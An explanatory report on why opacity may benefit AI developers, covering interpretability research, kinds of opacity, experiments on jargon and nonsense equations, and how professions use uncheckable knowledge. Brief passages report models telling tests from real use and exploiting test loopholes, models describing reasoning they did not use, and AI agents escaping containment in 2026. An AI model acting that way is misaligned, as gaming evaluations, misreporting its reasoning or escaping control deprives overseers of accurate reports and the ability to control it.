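# How opacity can benefit AI developers commercially and in reputation

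## What opacity means and when it counts as an asset

An AI system is opaque when a person affected by it cannot learn how it works, how it was made or what it can do. That person may be a customer, a patient, a judge, a rival engineer or even an employee of the company that made it. Opacity may benefit the developer, the company that trains an AI model and sells or releases it, though most writing on the subject treats opacity as a fault to fix. Buyers may think more highly of a product they cannot understand, rivals may find it harder to copy, and people it has harmed may struggle to prove what went wrong.

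The products in question are mostly general-purpose systems such as chatbots and coding assistants, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines by their ability to perform a wide variety of tasks. These systems are opaque partly because companies withhold information and partly because of how companies build them.

### Why the makers of a model may not understand it

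An ordinary program follows instructions that people wrote. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) gives the example of a food delivery app that lets customers tip their driver because a programmer added that function. If a tip goes to the wrong driver, an engineer can read the code and find the mistake.

No such line of code produces the answers of a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot. Its developers set up a mathematical structure containing billions of adjustable numbers and train it on text to predict the next word or piece of a word. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure changes the numbers slightly to make the next predictions a little more accurate. More training then turns this predictor into an assistant. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished model follows. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*,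 a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) explains that a language model's network chains together many simple mathematical operations on strings of numbers that represent words. Developers can look at any of these numbers, but there are billions of them and they carry no labels. The article compares the developer to a gardener who has watered a tomato plant and weeded around it but still couldn't explain how the plant works.

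Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example of what researchers find when they examine a model's internal computation. Anthropic traced how one of its Claude models added 36 and 59. Two processes ran in parallel, one estimating the sum and the other working out the last digit exactly, and together they gave 95. No one at Anthropic had designed this method. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the method taught in schools, in which the 1 is carried.

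So asking a model is a poor way to find out how it works. The same doubt applies to the chain of thought, the text in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In one case, a model wrote that it had calculated a cosine, but Anthropic's tools showed no sign that it had. But the tools captured only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and a person needed several hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words.

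Interpretability means both how well people can understand how a model reaches its outputs and the research that tries to improve that understanding. The progress of that research came into open dispute in the autumn of 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread its classic evidence that networks are hopelessly tangled. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, believes that researchers can now understand most neurons, the small computing units of a network, in models with up to trillions of adjustable numbers. A technical companion published in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reported that neurons are predictable, that short descriptions fit them, and that only a few matter at any one moment.

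The finding that few neurons matter rested on a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 openly available models, counting how many neurons each must keep active per word or word-piece for its predictions to stay nearly as good. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, with the share falling from 37.9 to 21.5 percent in Google's Gemma 3 family. The absolute number still rose, and the largest Gemma 3 needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Other researchers had broader objections. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models is understood, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. *Neural Networks Are 'Already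 Clean' Says the Researcher* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought Cammarata had used the word "readable" too loosely.

These positions are closer than they look, since a researcher can know a neuron's main job without being able to explain an answer that thousands of neurons produced together. For developers' incentives, the trend matters more than the exact percentage. If Cammarata is even partly right, developers will later be able to explain some of what they cannot explain today, and whatever remains unexplained after that will be so because someone decided to leave it that way.

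### Three kinds of opacity and their remedies

The standard way of sorting these cases comes from the sociologist Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*. Burrell wrote before chatbots were common and had in mind systems such as spam filters, credit scoring and the detection of card fraud. Burrell distinguished:

- *secrecy*, where a company or a state deliberately withholds what it knows;
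- *technical illiteracy*, where the information exists but the people who need it lack the training to read it;
- *inherent complexity*, where the characteristics and the scale of machine learning leave even experts unable to follow the system.

Suppose an insurance company wants to buy a chatbot to answer customers' questions about claims. It asks the vendor how often the chatbot gives wrong answers, and the vendor refuses to tell it, saying the figures are confidential. This is secrecy, and the insurer can try to overcome it by bargaining or, if that fails, through the law. It can refuse to buy without the figures, or agree to have an outside auditor see them under a confidentiality agreement. The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone, in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (2026), advises buyers to ask exactly what a disclosure would compromise. A claim of ownership may justify withholding source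 code, but it does not explain why an error rate has to stay private.

Now suppose the vendor hands everything over. The insurer receives several hundred pages of results and a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model on its tests, limits and safeguards. Nobody in the claims department can tell whether the results are good. More disclosure would not help this buyer. It needs someone independent of the vendor to interpret what it already has.

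Finally, suppose the insurer has hired such a person, and one day the chatbot promises a customer a payment that the policy rules out. Even the vendor's own engineers may not know why. The insurer then has to rely on what people can establish from outside the model: what data went into it, how often it errs and on which questions, and how the vendor tested it. The insurer can also restrict what the chatbot may promise and have a person check the rest. Explaining more than that will require progress in interpretability research.

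The wrong remedy for opacity wastes the buyer's money. An expert cannot interpret figures that the vendor refuses to release, and an order to publish the model's internal numbers would give the insurer billions of them with no explanation. A vendor can also benefit from confusing secrecy with complexity, because "it is too complex" sounds more respectable than "we would rather not tell you". Cofone replies that complexity doesn't prevent a company from answering questions about outcomes. A company can count how many claimants its system rejected without knowing why the system rejected any of them.

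In practice, the kinds of opacity also reinforce one another. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) observes that the creators of large language models do not fully understand them, and that a few private firms build and study the most capable models and give outsiders limited access. University researchers who might reduce the complexity cannot do so for models they cannot examine.

Candour also has limits, because a developer could publish every result it has and still not know the full abilities of its model. Much of a system card comes from capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, including dangerous things such as helping to make a weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

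### A test for calling opacity an asset

Opacity is an asset to a developer if the same product would earn the developer less money, trust or protection once people understood it. The comparison is between two states of the world in which the product is identical and only the understanding differs. Imagine that companies pay $30 a month per employee for a chatbot they know only by its answers. If they would pay $25 after learning how it works, opacity is worth $5 a month per employee to the developer. If they would pay $35, opacity is a liability of the same size. (The figures are invented.)

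The definition leaves open who does the understanding, and opacity can help or hurt a developer depending on who that is. For example, a developer may lose money if a rival learns its training methods but gain money if a hospital learns them. Opacity can also affect money, trust and protection differently. A company that publishes its error rates may win over cautious customers but also give a plaintiff evidence against it.

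People who learn how a product works usually also learn how good it is. If sales fall after a disclosure, the mystery may have attracted buyers, or buyers may have discovered that the product fails one time in five. Opacity was an asset in both cases, but in the second it was valuable only because it hid a defect, so a developer with a sound product would not benefit in that way.

Experiments can separate these effects best. A researcher shows two randomly chosen groups the same answers from the same system and tells both the same thing about its accuracy, but explains to only one group how the system works. The researcher then measures what each group would pay or how far it relies on the answers. This isolates the effect of understanding, though participants spend little of their own money and seldom have long to learn. Prices from real markets avoid that weakness. Researchers can compare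 what customers pay for two models of similar measured ability, one well documented and one not, if they can rule out speed, service and brand as causes of the price difference.

Natural experiments lie between the two. A law, leak or court order exposes one company's information at a time it did not choose, while similar companies stay closed, and researchers track what happens to sales, share prices or lawsuits. If a court order sends documents to the opposing lawyers in confidence, researchers can learn something about the value of legal protection, but not about how customers would react, because customers never see the documents.

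Finding that successful developers are secretive would not show that secrecy helped them succeed. Success may come first, since a company with a leading model has more worth hiding and more lawyers to help hide it. Or a company's size may explain both its success and its secrecy. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they make public, but it does not measure what they earn from secrecy.

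### Incentive and intention

Accusations about opacity tend to conflate three claims: that opacity benefits developers, that they know it does, and that they keep things opaque for that reason. Cofone describes a case that shows why each claim needs its own evidence. The case concerns an insurer's prediction tool rather than a chatbot, but it is unusually well documented.

The American health insurer UnitedHealth used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. A US Senate investigation found that the company's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the tool came into use. According to a lawsuit, patients who appealed a denial won about nine times in ten, but fewer than one patient in five hundred appealed. UnitedHealth fought for years to limit what it had to reveal about the tool, but in March 2026 a federal court in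 Minnesota ordered it to produce internal documents.

Opacity plausibly saved the insurer money here, because it doesn't have to pay when nobody contests a denial, but the figures do not prove this. Patients may have stayed silent because they were ill or found the procedure exhausting, and might have done so even if they had known all about the tool. The success rate on appeal also can't be applied to all denials, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The evidence about what the company knew is stronger, because the figures were its own and Cofone writes that it knew both. Cofone infers that UnitedHealth resisted disclosure because disclosure would have revealed what the tool was doing. That may well be right, but companies in American lawsuits often resist handing over even harmless documents, and only internal records or testimony could show which reason mattered most.

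For developers of language models, it is even easier for one of these claims to be true without the others. A developer that cannot explain its own model may profit from the mystery without having done anything to create it, and perhaps without noticing. Another may withhold details because it sincerely believes they would help criminals, and gain an advantage over its rivals as a side effect. A third may guard its methods for commercial reasons and be wrong about their value. To show that profit is the reason for a developer's silence, one would want to see its conduct change when the profit disappears but its other reasons remain.

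### The claim that opacity costs developers money

Some people in the industry argue that developers have a commercial incentive to make AI less opaque. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that companies don't use AI for many high-stakes financial and safety-critical tasks because nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour. In mortgage assessment, the law is also an obstacle because it requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions. Amodei announced that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, and urged competitors who disliked the prospect to invest in it themselves. Anthropic sells AI, so this is a seller's opinion of its own market, and in April 2025 the advantage was still a hope. There is separate evidence on whether making models interpretable is profitable.

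Opacity can also reduce trust in AI systems and developers' control over them. Bengio and colleagues warn that malfunctions, misuse and wider disruption can erode trust and slow adoption. Their warning is about failures rather than opacity, but failures are harder to prevent in a system its developers don't understand. According to the same news summary that reported Hilton's estimate, leading firms lost control of groups of their AI agents in the summer of 2026, when the agents escaped containment and caused disruption on the public internet, often without the firms' knowledge.

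Both views can be right, for different customers. A mortgage lender that must explain each refusal cannot use a model whose decisions no one can explain. An advertising agency that uses a model to write slogans doesn't need an explanation, because it can judge the slogans by reading them.

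## Why people may credit what they cannot follow

Many buyers of AI cannot check a product as easily as an advertising agency checks a slogan. Buyers who cannot understand a system card still form an opinion of the developer. For decades before chatbots existed, psychologists studied how people judge sources they cannot understand, mostly using lectures, essays and scientific papers.

A reader who can't follow a passage may think that the subject is difficult, that the writer explained it badly, or that they know too little themselves. Readers with the right training can check the content to find out which is true, but others have to rely on clues such as who wrote the passage and how hard such passages usually are. Readers who blame the subject or their own ignorance credit the writer with understanding something they don't, while those who blame the writer think less of the writer.

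Readers are sometimes right to give credit for difficult writing. *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science* (Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues) analysed 299 attempts to repeat published studies and found that the papers whose results held up tended to use detailed and complex language. But writers can also use complex language just to impress. *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) reports that 86 percent of 110 Stanford undergraduates said they had used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent.

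### Gurus and management journals

In *The Guru Effect*, the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber (2010) observes that readers of intellectual gurus too often judge profound what they have failed to grasp. He traces this to the ordinary habit of trusting people who know more than we do. When a trusted author writes something puzzling, a reader tends to look for an interpretation that would make it worth saying. A reader who finds an interesting thought after an hour's work credits the author with it, even if the thought was the reader's own. Sperber argues that the effect can keep growing across a population, because each admirer's praise adds to the author's authority, so the next reader starts with more trust and works harder to find an interpretation.

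If Sperber is right, obscurity should help authors who already have a reputation and do little for unknown ones. A famous hoax seems to fit only in part, because its audience admired an obscure lecture but thought they had followed it. In 1973 Naftulin and colleagues reported that they had given an actor the name Dr. Fox and an impressive false biography, and sent him to lecture on game theory in medical education. The lecture consisted of double talk, contradictions and meaningless references. None of the 55 social workers, psychiatrists, educators and other professionals who heard it noticed, and they called it clear and stimulating.

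J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School based a hypothesis about research on the hoax. In *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige* (1980), he proposed that an unintelligible text from a respectable source raises readers' opinion of its author. He suggested that readers who have spent an hour on a paper and learned nothing would like to think the hour was worth it, and can do so by believing the paper was very advanced.

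Armstrong's first test compared ten management journals. Twenty academics ranked or rated their prestige, and an earlier study had scored their difficulty with the Flesch test, which uses only the length of sentences and words:

reading ease = 207 − 1.02 × (words per sentence) − 0.85 × (syllables per 100 words)

The journals that were harder to read had more prestige, with a correlation of 0.67 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But there were only ten journals, and after correcting for the small sample, Armstrong estimated that difficulty accounted for only 13 percent of the variation in prestige. Much of the result also depends on *Supervisory Management*, which was both the easiest journal to read and the least prestigious. Without it, the correlation in Armstrong's published figures drops to about 0.48, which could easily arise by chance among nine journals.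 Leading journals may also be harder to read simply because they publish harder research.

To deal with that last objection, Armstrong rewrote the concluding sections of four published papers, trying to keep the content the same. He wrote an easier-to-read version of all four and a harder version of two. Thirty-two management professors, most of whom had refereed for journals, rated the competence of the research from 1 to 7 without knowing who had written it. The easier versions scored between 2.9 and 3.7, and the originals between 3.6 and 4.6. The two harder versions scored slightly lower than their originals (3.6 against 3.9, and 4.1 against 4.3).

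The professors rated research lower when its prose was easy, but making normal academic prose harder did not raise their ratings. Armstrong simplified the prose partly by cutting adverbs and adjectives, so the professors may have rated the easy versions lower because they lacked words like "probably" that made the conclusions sound careful. Armstrong claimed only modest support for the hypothesis.

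Hartley, Trueman and Meadows reviewed the evidence from journals in 1988 and judged it weak. They found an average correlation between readability and prestige, weighted by sample size, of −0.05, meaning that journals that were harder to read had more prestige, but only negligibly. Armstrong (1989), in *Readability and Prestige in Scientific Journals*, replied that an unweighted average of the same studies gave −0.24. Even then, readability would account for only about 6 percent of the variation in prestige.

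Armstrong's reply also contained a better idea, which is that writing may have to be hard enough to look like science, but difficulty beyond that threshold adds nothing. This would explain why the professors marked down only the easy versions, and why comparisons of journals that are all hard to read find so little effect. But Armstrong arrived at the idea after seeing the results, so it needed new tests, and these would have to include some very easy texts.

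### A meaningless equation

Long words slow readers down but rarely stop them from understanding a text. In *The nonsense math effect* (2012), Kimmo Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, tested how readers judge something that nobody could understand. He recruited 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each read summaries of two real papers and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One paper was about food sharing among the Meriam people of the Torres Strait, and the other was about how a criminal record affects black and white job seekers.

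Eriksson picked one of the two summaries at random and added a sentence about a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation. Eriksson had adapted the sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and neither summary mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for. The table shows how many points higher people rated a summary when it included the equation.

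| Field of the participant's degree | Participants | Advantage from the equation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The overall advantage is unlikely to be due to chance, and so are the advantages in the humanities and social sciences and in the "other" group. The small drop among people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology could well be due to chance. The 13.9-point advantage comes from only 31 people, and the true figure for such readers could plausibly lie between about 5 and 22 points. People who had read more than a hundred research reports were no better protected than those who had read between ten and a hundred, so familiarity with research apparently did not help. Training in a mathematical subject apparently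 did, although, as Eriksson points out, people who choose such subjects may also differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with mathematics.

The added sentence puzzled people, but it also indicated that the researchers had built a model, and someone who can't check a model may reasonably give some credit for the extra work. Eriksson did not test an equally irrelevant sentence in plain English, so the experiment cannot separate the appeal of mystery from that of apparent effort. A developer who fills a report with formulas might benefit from either.

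### Irrelevant neuroscience

A larger group of experiments uses neuroscience in place of mathematics. Deena Weisberg and colleagues began this work in 2008 with short explanations of psychological findings, such as the finding that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only repeats the finding. Some participants read versions with an added remark that brain scans had implicated frontal lobe circuits, though this explained nothing further.

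The participants were 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and students but not to the experts, and it made good explanations less satisfying to the experts.

Later experiments confirmed the effect but found it small. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, found that people preferred longer explanations, but also that neuroscience raised ratings regardless of length. It raised the average rating from 0.11 to 0.34 on a scale from −3 to 3, about a third of the difference between a good and a bad explanation. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, tested 430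 people online and again found that neuroscience raised ratings mostly among less expert readers. They cite a pooled analysis of 60 experiments with some 13,800 participants that found a mild effect among laypeople.

Väth and colleagues also reported results from a university course where students had rated a single one of these explanations almost every year since 2008. Among 887 students, the good explanation scored 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, on a scale from −2 to 2. The pattern became stable only after about 400 students had taken part. Single classes of around 50 gave quite different results, and many of the older experiments on this subject were no bigger than that.

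It is less clear that people were responding to something they couldn't understand. Weisberg and colleagues compared technical terms from neuroscience with plain references to the brain and found no difference in their effect. The phrase "brain scans" is easy to understand, so people may instead have been impressed because neuroscience is respected, or because they expect a mental event to have a physical cause.

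Looking scientific does not always make a claim more persuasive. In *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) found that adding a picture of a brain to an article had little or no effect on its credibility. They had repeated, ten times and with nearly 2,000 people, an early experiment that suggested such a picture made an article more credible. People's existing beliefs also matter. In two experiments reported in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (Scurich and Shniderman, 2014), people judged a neuroscience study sound when its result agreed with their views and faulted the identical study when it did not.

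### Why hard writing usually counts against the writer

Oppenheimer expected students who needlessly complicated their essays to look less intelligent as a result. He based this prediction on processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in information. People often treat this ease as a sign of something else. Earlier experiments had found that they are more likely to believe a statement that is easy to take in, and to like what it describes. They might judge authors in the same way.

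In the first of five experiments, 71 Stanford students each read part of an application to study English literature and decided whether to admit the applicant. Some read the original, some read a version in which Oppenheimer had replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym from a word processor's thesaurus, and some read a version with a third as many replacements. On a scale from −7 (confident rejection) to 7 (confident acceptance), the originals averaged 0.67, the moderately complicated versions −0.17 and the most complicated −2.1.

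The students may have given lower ratings because the thesaurus replacements made the English clumsy. Oppenheimer therefore reversed the procedure and replaced the long words in a sociology dissertation summary with shorter ones. If mechanical replacement were the problem, this version should also have been rated lower, but students rated its author's intelligence at 4.80 out of 7, against 4.26 for the original. In another experiment, Oppenheimer kept the wording the same and printed an application in a font that was hard to read. The rating of the applicant's intelligence fell from 4.50 to 4.04, although the applicant had not chosen the font.

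The fifth experiment had the opposite result. Oppenheimer printed some copies of an application with low toner, which made the text faint and streaky. Students who read these copies rated the applicant as more intelligent than students with clean copies did (5.0 versus 4.0). Oppenheimer's explanation is that they could see why the text was hard to read, knew it wasn't the applicant's fault, and made too much allowance for it.

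Only 27 students took part in that last experiment, and Oppenheimer's evidence is generally weaker than the paper suggests. Oppenheimer reported that chance would produce differences as large as those in the first two experiments less than 5 times in 100. The standard calculation from the published figures gives about 9 times in 100 for the first and 6 for the second. But the four experiments in which the difficulty had no obvious cause all had results in the same direction, and they used different texts and made them difficult in different ways.

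The printer result may be the most relevant to AI. Most people have heard that AI is complicated, so a buyer who can't follow a developer's account can blame the subject rather than the developer, much as the students could blame the printer rather than the applicant. Oppenheimer did not test whether the effect of faint print extends to difficult subjects, so this is an inference.

### What tips the verdict

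Eriksson's readers rated a text higher when it contained nonsense, while Oppenheimer's rated one lower when it contained long words. Expertise is the most obvious explanation for the difference, but it cannot be the whole explanation. People trained in mathematical subjects ignored the equation, and neuroscientists were not taken in by the talk about the brain. Their knowledge of the added material was more useful than general experience of reading research. But Oppenheimer's students preferred the simpler dissertation without being sociologists, and Armstrong's professors marked easy prose down despite their expertise in management.

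Whether a reader can work through the difficulty at all may matter more. A student who gets to the end of a sentence full of long synonyms finds a simple thought and knows that the long words were unnecessary, but someone who can't read equations can't tell whether they were needed. Oppenheimer acknowledged that Stanford students are well educated and may have understood the texts despite the vocabulary.

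Sperber's theory suggests that whether difficult prose helps an author depends on the author's standing, and Oppenheimer's second experiment tests this. Thirty-nine students read either an easier or a harder English translation of a paragraph by Descartes. Half knew that Descartes had written it, and half thought the author was anonymous. Students who knew the author rated his intelligence much higher, but the harder translation received lower ratings in both groups. The ratings were 6.5 for the easier translation and 5.6 for the harder one when students knew the author, and 4.7 and 4.0 when they did not. This counts against a simple version of the guru effect, though 39 students may have been too few to reveal a moderate one. Both translations were also readable, whereas Sperber's theory concerns texts that readers fail to grasp.

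Readers may also forgive difficulty where they expect it, as in a dissertation or a legal contract. Students in the dissertation experiment preferred the simpler version of a text that they would have expected to be hard, which seems to contradict this. But they still rated that version 4.9 out of 7 for difficulty, against 5.6 for the original, so it may still have been above Armstrong's threshold and hard enough to look like scholarship.

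*How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) provides the best and most recent evidence on how these results fit together. Cruz and Lombrozo noticed that studies in which jargon helped had usually added it to poor explanations and asked how satisfying these were, while studies in which it hurt had usually substituted it for plain words in good explanations and asked how easy these were to understand. They varied all of these factors in nine preregistered experiments with 6,698 people.

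One example was a candy that gives off light when crushed. The circular explanation said only that crushing the candy can produce light. The complete one described how crushing hard sugar builds up static electricity, which discharges and produces visible light. Adding jargon about "charged leptons" and "electromagnetic waves" made the circular explanation more satisfying but had no effect on the complete one. Replacing plain words with jargon made the complete explanation less satisfying. In most of these comparisons, jargon also made the explanation harder to understand.

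Cruz and Lombrozo concluded that people notice the gap in a circular explanation but assume that the jargon fills it. Participants reported fewer gaps in circular explanations that contained jargon, and this largely accounted for their greater satisfaction. When the researchers replaced "hydrolysis" with the made-up word "dryholysis", people still found the explanation more satisfying than the version without jargon. This account also explains why plain references to the brain worked as well as technical ones, since either can seem to fill a gap.

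A vendor might give the circular explanation that its chatbot is accurate because of its "advanced accuracy optimisation" (an invented phrase). By these results, the technical term should make that explanation more satisfying to a customer who doesn't know better. A vendor with a complete explanation would satisfy readers more by giving it in plain words. But jargon also made people think that the source of an explanation had more expertise, whether the explanation was complete or circular. A developer could therefore gain a reputation for expertise from a report that its customers find harder to understand.

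Cruz and Lombrozo also worry that if language models learn from people's liking for jargon, they might start to include it in explanations by default, whether or not it helps anyone understand. This is a conjecture, and the experiments did not involve AI products, which other researchers have tested directly.

### When a wrong rating costs nothing

People in these experiments had almost nothing at stake, and they lost no money if a meaningless equation impressed them. Eriksson paid 50 cents for about five minutes' work, and Weisberg and colleagues paid their online participants 20 cents. Oppenheimer's students mostly filled in questionnaires for course credit. Online participants also reported their own qualifications, and some may have claimed a degree they did not have.

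Higher stakes could weaken the effect. In the pooled analysis of neuroscience experiments, irrelevant brain talk affected how satisfied people felt more than it affected mock jurors' verdicts. Mock jurors still risk nothing themselves, but they have to decide about somebody else instead of reporting a feeling. A company about to spend a million dollars on software has much more reason to be careful, and it can hire someone who understands the technical parts. On the other hand, a single added sentence is very little exposure. None of these experiments followed people who had heard for years that a company employs the cleverest engineers in the world, and Sperber would expect the largest effect among those people.

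Buyers can also ask questions, which study participants usually could not do. Cruz and Lombrozo had people rate an explanation before and after trying to answer a further question about the same subject. Those who had read a circular explanation with jargon found it less satisfying the second time and saw more gaps in it. Asking people to explain the subject in their own words had a similar effect. A customer could test a sales presentation this way by trying to explain the product to a colleague before signing.

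## How professions draw authority from knowledge outsiders cannot check

Doctors, lawyers and accountants routinely serve clients who cannot check their work, and they have built lasting institutions around that fact, such as licences, examinations and professional associations. Scholars who study these institutions disagree about what gives experts their authority. Some think experts keep it by withholding part of their reasoning from outsiders, while the historian Theodore Porter thinks many experts could gain it only by writing their reasoning down.

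### Judgment and rules

The French sociologists Jamous and Peloille (1970) described occupations by their ratio of indetermination to technicality. Technicality is the part of the work that people can master and pass on as rules. Indetermination is the part that can't be reduced to rules, which others attribute to the worker's talent or experience. A payroll clerk's job is nearly all technicality, while a surgeon deciding whether to operate on a frail patient relies much more on indetermination. The ratio has no units, so it is useful for comparing occupations but can't measure any of them.

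Once someone has written down how to do a task, an employer can give it to cheaper staff, a rival occupation can learn it, and a manager can check whether the worker did it properly. Work that rests on judgment is much harder to take over. If only members of the profession can recognise good judgment, they also get to choose and train their successors. Professionals therefore have a reason to describe their work as judgment even when written rules would be enough.

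Jamous and Peloille developed the idea from French hospital medicine, where doctors' work does require at least some judgment. According to *Forming a Medical Work-Object* (2017), theory and practice each make up roughly half of a French doctor's training, and a 1958 reform made practical teaching in hospitals central to it. Some of what students learn there would be hard to put in a textbook. *Complexity, Routines, and Reflexivity in Professional Work* explains that different diseases can produce nearly the same symptoms, and that two patients with the same disease may need different treatment because of allergies or other illnesses. But patients can't easily tell whether a doctor's work requires as much judgment as the profession claims.

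In *The System of Professions* (1988), the American sociologist Andrew Abbott studied how professions in England, France and the United States competed for jurisdiction, the control of a particular kind of work. He thought abstract knowledge helped them most in this competition. In a passage quoted in *The professions as an object of study* (2008), he observes that beauticians can obtain licences and estate agents can adopt a code of ethics, but that only "a knowledge system governed by abstractions can redefine its problems and tasks". Doctors, for example, used their general theory of disease to redescribe heavy drinking as an illness, which gave them a claim to a problem that had belonged to priests and magistrates.

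Abbott also saw risks in professional knowledge that is too routine or too abstract. If a diagnosis always leads to the same treatment, he wrote, people may demand that someone cheaper provide it. Carrigan (2023), who applies this argument to generative AI, adds that too loose a link between diagnosis and treatment also threatens the profession. A printed table could replace a financial adviser who recommends the same fund to everyone over fifty. If another adviser talks about the nature of risk but can't say how it bears on a client's pension, the client may reasonably suspect guesswork. Knowledge that is too abstract loses authority because nobody can see what problem it solves. Armstrong had suggested that difficulty stops helping an author beyond some threshold, whereas on Abbott's account too much abstraction does harm.

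### When experts give up their discretion

*Trust in Numbers* (Porter, 1995) argues that experts adopt explicit rules when others distrust them and they are too weak to insist on their own judgment. This contradicts the common assumption that experts use formulas and statistics to shut the public out. Porter restates the argument in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996).

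In the 1920s and 1930s, leading American accountants argued that figures alone often mislead and that investors would do better to rely on an accountant's interpretation. Government regulators wanted standard categories because they feared that investors would lose confidence in company accounts. The accountants largely lost, and had to set up their own standards board to stop the Securities and Exchange Commission from dictating everything. In the nineteenth century, British actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers, had successfully resisted similar pressure to explain how they reached their decisions.

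The US Army Corps of Engineers gave up its discretion more slowly. A 1936 law allowed it to build flood defences only if it found that the benefits exceeded the costs. At first this changed little, because the congressmen who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts and didn't examine the sums closely. But electricity companies and railways, which stood to lose business to public dams and canals, sent representatives to hearings to ask how the Corps had forecast traffic and which interest rate it had assumed. They rarely won these disputes, but they made the agency's discretion hard to defend.

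A rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, did more damage. Both it and the Corps wanted to build a dam on the Kings River in California, and their different methods of counting benefits gave contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight lasted more than ten years. To avoid another one, officials worked out uniform methods and brought in economists to apply them.

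These cases suggest that experts open up when a doubter has the power to block their work and they can't settle the matter in private. Experts who face no powerful challenger can keep asking to be taken on trust. Porter and the French sociologists agree that rules take away some of experts' independence, but Porter adds that an expert with little standing may gain credibility by giving it up. He describes the influence of cost-benefit economists as "power grounded in a presumption of impotence", because officials let them near important decisions on the assumption that they merely follow the rules. By the same reasoning, an AI developer with an unquestioned reputation would explain little, or at least less than one facing hostile regulators or sceptical hospitals.

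Porter's argument risks being circular. Porter suggests defining an elite as those entitled to use discretion in public matters, then treats the accountants' obedience to rules as a sign that they were not one. On that definition, elites always keep their discretion. A fair test needs a separate measure of a group's strength, such as how many powerful opponents it has. The case of the Corps holds up better on this test than that of the accountants, because the Corps's opponents attacked before the detailed methods appeared.

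Explicit methods may also do little to inform the public. Porter remarks that very few shareholders can understand audited accounts, and that legal accounts can be thoroughly misleading. Auditors seldom add a plain opinion on whether the company is sound, partly because angry investors could sue them if it proved wrong. The blog Surfing Complexity (2024), reviewing Porter's book, connects it to the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's worry that experts who must justify themselves to non-experts start making the decisions that are easiest to justify. For example, a doctor might order a test mainly because it will look good in the file.

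### Why lawyers write as they do

If any profession keeps clients dependent by being hard to follow, one would expect it to be the law. The cognitive scientists Eric Martínez, Francis Mollica and Edward Gibson tested this idea along with several others in 2023. MIT News' *Even lawyers don’t like legalese* lists five explanations that they considered for convoluted legal writing:

- lawyers know the style so well that they don't notice how hard it is for others;
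- lawyers copy old documents;
- lawyers want to sound like lawyers to their colleagues;
- lawyers want to preserve their monopoly and justify their fees;
- legal matters are too complex for plain words.

In one experiment, 105 American lawyers read contract extracts in either legalese or plainer English. They remembered about 45 percent of the legalese and just over 50 percent of the plainer English. In an earlier experiment, people without legal training had remembered about 38 percent of the legalese and between 45 and 50 percent of the plainer version. Laypeople therefore remembered about as much of the plainer contracts as lawyers did of the legalese.

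The researchers then asked more than a hundred other lawyers to rate such extracts. These lawyers thought the plain versions were better and just as enforceable, and that clients would be more likely to agree to them. They also said they would be more likely to hire whoever wrote them, much as Oppenheimer's students thought better of authors who used short words. The researchers concluded that copying was the only remaining explanation for legalese. Templates save lawyers time and money and seem less risky, according to Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows*.

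NAPCO's *Why is legalese so bewildering?* explains that the idea about fees failed because lawyers believe clients prefer plain contracts, which they would hardly believe if they used obscure ones to make clients pay more. This is good evidence that lawyers don't expect legalese to impress clients, but little evidence about whether legalese makes clients need a lawyer. A client who understands a plain contract may be happy to sign it and see no reason to pay someone to explain it. The lawyers did not estimate what they could charge for either version, and few people would tell a researcher that they make documents obscure for money. A profession can also profit from a habit that none of its members adopted to make money.

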